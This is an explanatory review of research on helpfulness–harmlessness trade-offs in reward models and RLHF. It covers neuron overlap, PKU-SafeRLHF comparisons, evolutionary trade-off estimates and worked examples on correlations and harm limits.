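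The evidence from inside the models is more convincing. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to either goal lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point.

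The researchers then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialized model into the mixed one. The two sets of copied activity usually changed accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but there was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tasks. Helpfulness and harmlessness seem to compete for some of the same neurons, at least in models this small and on questions about when to refuse.

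### When overlap helps

Correlated criteria can also help a reward model learn. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that outputs both an overall score, learned from pairwise preferences, and separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Both outputs use the same internal representation of the response, so training one affects the other.

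Each output did better than when trained alone. With a small model and 40,000 preference pairs, accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs rose from 66% to 81% for the overall score, and from 57% to 76% for the average of the quality scores. None of the human-rated qualities in this experiment was a harm, so the model improved at judging safety without separate safety scores. With ten times as many preference pairs and a different set of quality scores, the overall score's accuracy rose less, from 74% to 79%.

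Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average quality score, assuming the two are positively correlated. That assumption is plausible for correctness and coherence, but not for requests where the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. A good average can also include one very bad score, which matters more for harms than for verbosity.

The sign of the correlation may explain why this study found a benefit where Tanwar and Atanasova found interference. When two criteria usually favor the same response, the model can learn something about one from examples of the other, but when they favor opposite responses, it has to learn when each should take priority.

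### Separate and single preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF

Ji and colleagues compared training on separate judgments of helpfulness and harm with training on single overall choices. They trained three models each way and measured how often each one beat its original version:

| Model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
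| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgments gave better results in all six comparisons, though the improvement in harmlessness for Alpaca1 was only 0.4 points.

The training algorithm also differed, so the separate judgments may not account for all of the improvement. With single choices, the researchers trained one reward model and maximized its score. With separate judgments, they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximized helpfulness while keeping the cost below a limit. The cost model also learned from safety labels, which the single choices lacked.

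The choice of dataset sometimes mattered more than whether the judgments were single or separate. When Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca2 on separate judgments from BeaverTails, it won on harmlessness 63.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% when they used PKU-SafeRLHF. For Alpaca1, the gap between the datasets was less than 3 percentage points.

Setting a limit on harm, instead of subtracting it from the reward, avoids one kind of double counting. If the average harm score must stay below zero, adding four copies of the same score gives the same limit as using one. But if the sum contains three copies of a privacy score and one insult score, privacy still counts for more than insult.

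This experiment separates helpfulness from harm, but it combines all 19 harm categories into one cost because annotators compared responses on harmlessness as a whole.

### Estimated trade-offs between objectives

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *EvoPref*, estimated how much helpfulness developers must give up to make a language model safer. They evolved many variants of one model, scoring each on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and breeding new variants from the most successful ones. The final collections held 187 variants on average.

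Across these variants, helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.67. Honesty correlated only weakly with both, at −0.31 with helpfulness and 0.18 with harmlessness. The three scores have about 2.2 effective dimensions. The scores came from other models and a set of 100 factual questions, not from people.

The selection of variants probably exaggerates the conflict. The algorithm favors variants that no other variant beats on every objective. If a developer had only two objectives and kept only such variants, any variant that was more helpful than another would also be less harmless, because otherwise the other would have been dropped. The rank correlation among the kept variants would then be exactly −1, even if helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated among all the variants. Guo and colleagues used three objectives and also kept some weaker variants for diversity, so the effect should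 be smaller in their data. The −0.67 still describes the best variants found, not language models in general.

A poor trade-off can also come from the training method. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained single models to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When most of the training instructions asked for nearly equal mixtures, the model learned a good range of combinations of harmlessness and helpfulness. With humor and helpfulness, the same approach produced only a narrow range, and training on more extreme mixtures widened the range. Someone who tried only nearly equal mixtures might have concluded that few combinations of humor and helpfulness were possible.

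Comparisons between reward models depend just as much on the choice of criteria. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well reward models' internal representations predicted human labels on six criteria. No model ranked near the top on all six. Across the 11 models in their main results, accuracy on helpfulness correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on correctness but at −0.41 with accuracy on harmlessness.

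The negative correlation depends on two models that did little better than guessing on harmlessness. Without them, the correlation is +0.33. These figures also measure how well a reward model recognizes each quality, not how much of one quality a developer must sacrifice for another.

### Correlations across responses, prompts and trained models

The sign of an estimated trade-off can depend on what the researcher compares. Suppose three models each answer two prompts and receive scores from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and safety:

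| Model (invented scores) | Lasagne recipe: helpfulness | Lasagne recipe: safety | Former partner's email: helpfulness | Former partner's email: safety | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Medium | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Large | 9 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

Helpfulness and safety correlate at −1 among the three answers to the question about a former partner's email, because more detailed answers are both more useful and more dangerous. The recipes show no trade-off, since all of them are safe. The correlation across the models' averages is +1, because the larger models write better recipes and are also more careful with the dangerous request. The correlation across the two prompts is also positive, since the recipe prompt gets higher average scores on both criteria. Across all six responses, the correlation is 0.28.

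The large model has the best average on both criteria, so choosing among the three models involves no trade-off. But GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so anyone training a model with it needs to know how the two criteria correlate among those responses.

The same distinction affects double counting. As with pairwise preferences, four safety scores that correlate at 0.9 across a dataset might be uncorrelated among responses to a single prompt. Their total would then have twice the spread of any one score during GRPO training, rather than the 3.8 times implied by the dataset-wide correlation. A developer who adjusted the weights using that correlation would make safety count for too little.

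The prompts also limit which combinations of scores are possible. If helpfulness means doing what the user asked, no answer to a request for a working attack can be both fully helpful and fully safe. Suppose 20% of prompts are such requests and a model answers the rest perfectly. Refusing the dangerous requests gives an average of 8 out of 10 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, while complying gives 10 and 8. If half the prompts are dangerous, refusing gives 5 and 10, while complying gives 10 and 5. The trade-off then looks more than twice as severe, although the model responds to each prompt in the same way.

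### Separate harm scores or one merged score

None of these experiments compares a model trained on separate harm scores with one trained on a single merged score while keeping everything else the same. BeaverTails compared three harm scores, but each score merged the harms into one number.

A test of training on several harm scores needs care, because adding the scores with fixed weights merges them into one. A model trained on the sum of four harm scores gets the same rewards as one trained on four times their average. Separate scores make a difference only if the training method treats them separately, for instance by setting a limit for each harm.

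Suppose a model's responses average 4 out of 10 for privacy violation and 0 for three other harms. The average across all four harms is 1, so the model meets a limit of 1 on the merged score but breaks a limit of 1 on privacy. If the four harms always rose and fell together by the same amount, the two kinds of limit would give the same result.

A fair comparison would use the same prompts, judge and algorithm for both models, with the limits adjusted so that both refuse harmless requests equally often. The researchers would then measure each harm on new prompts, including some likely to elicit one harm but not the others. If separate limits are useful, the two models should differ most on these prompts.
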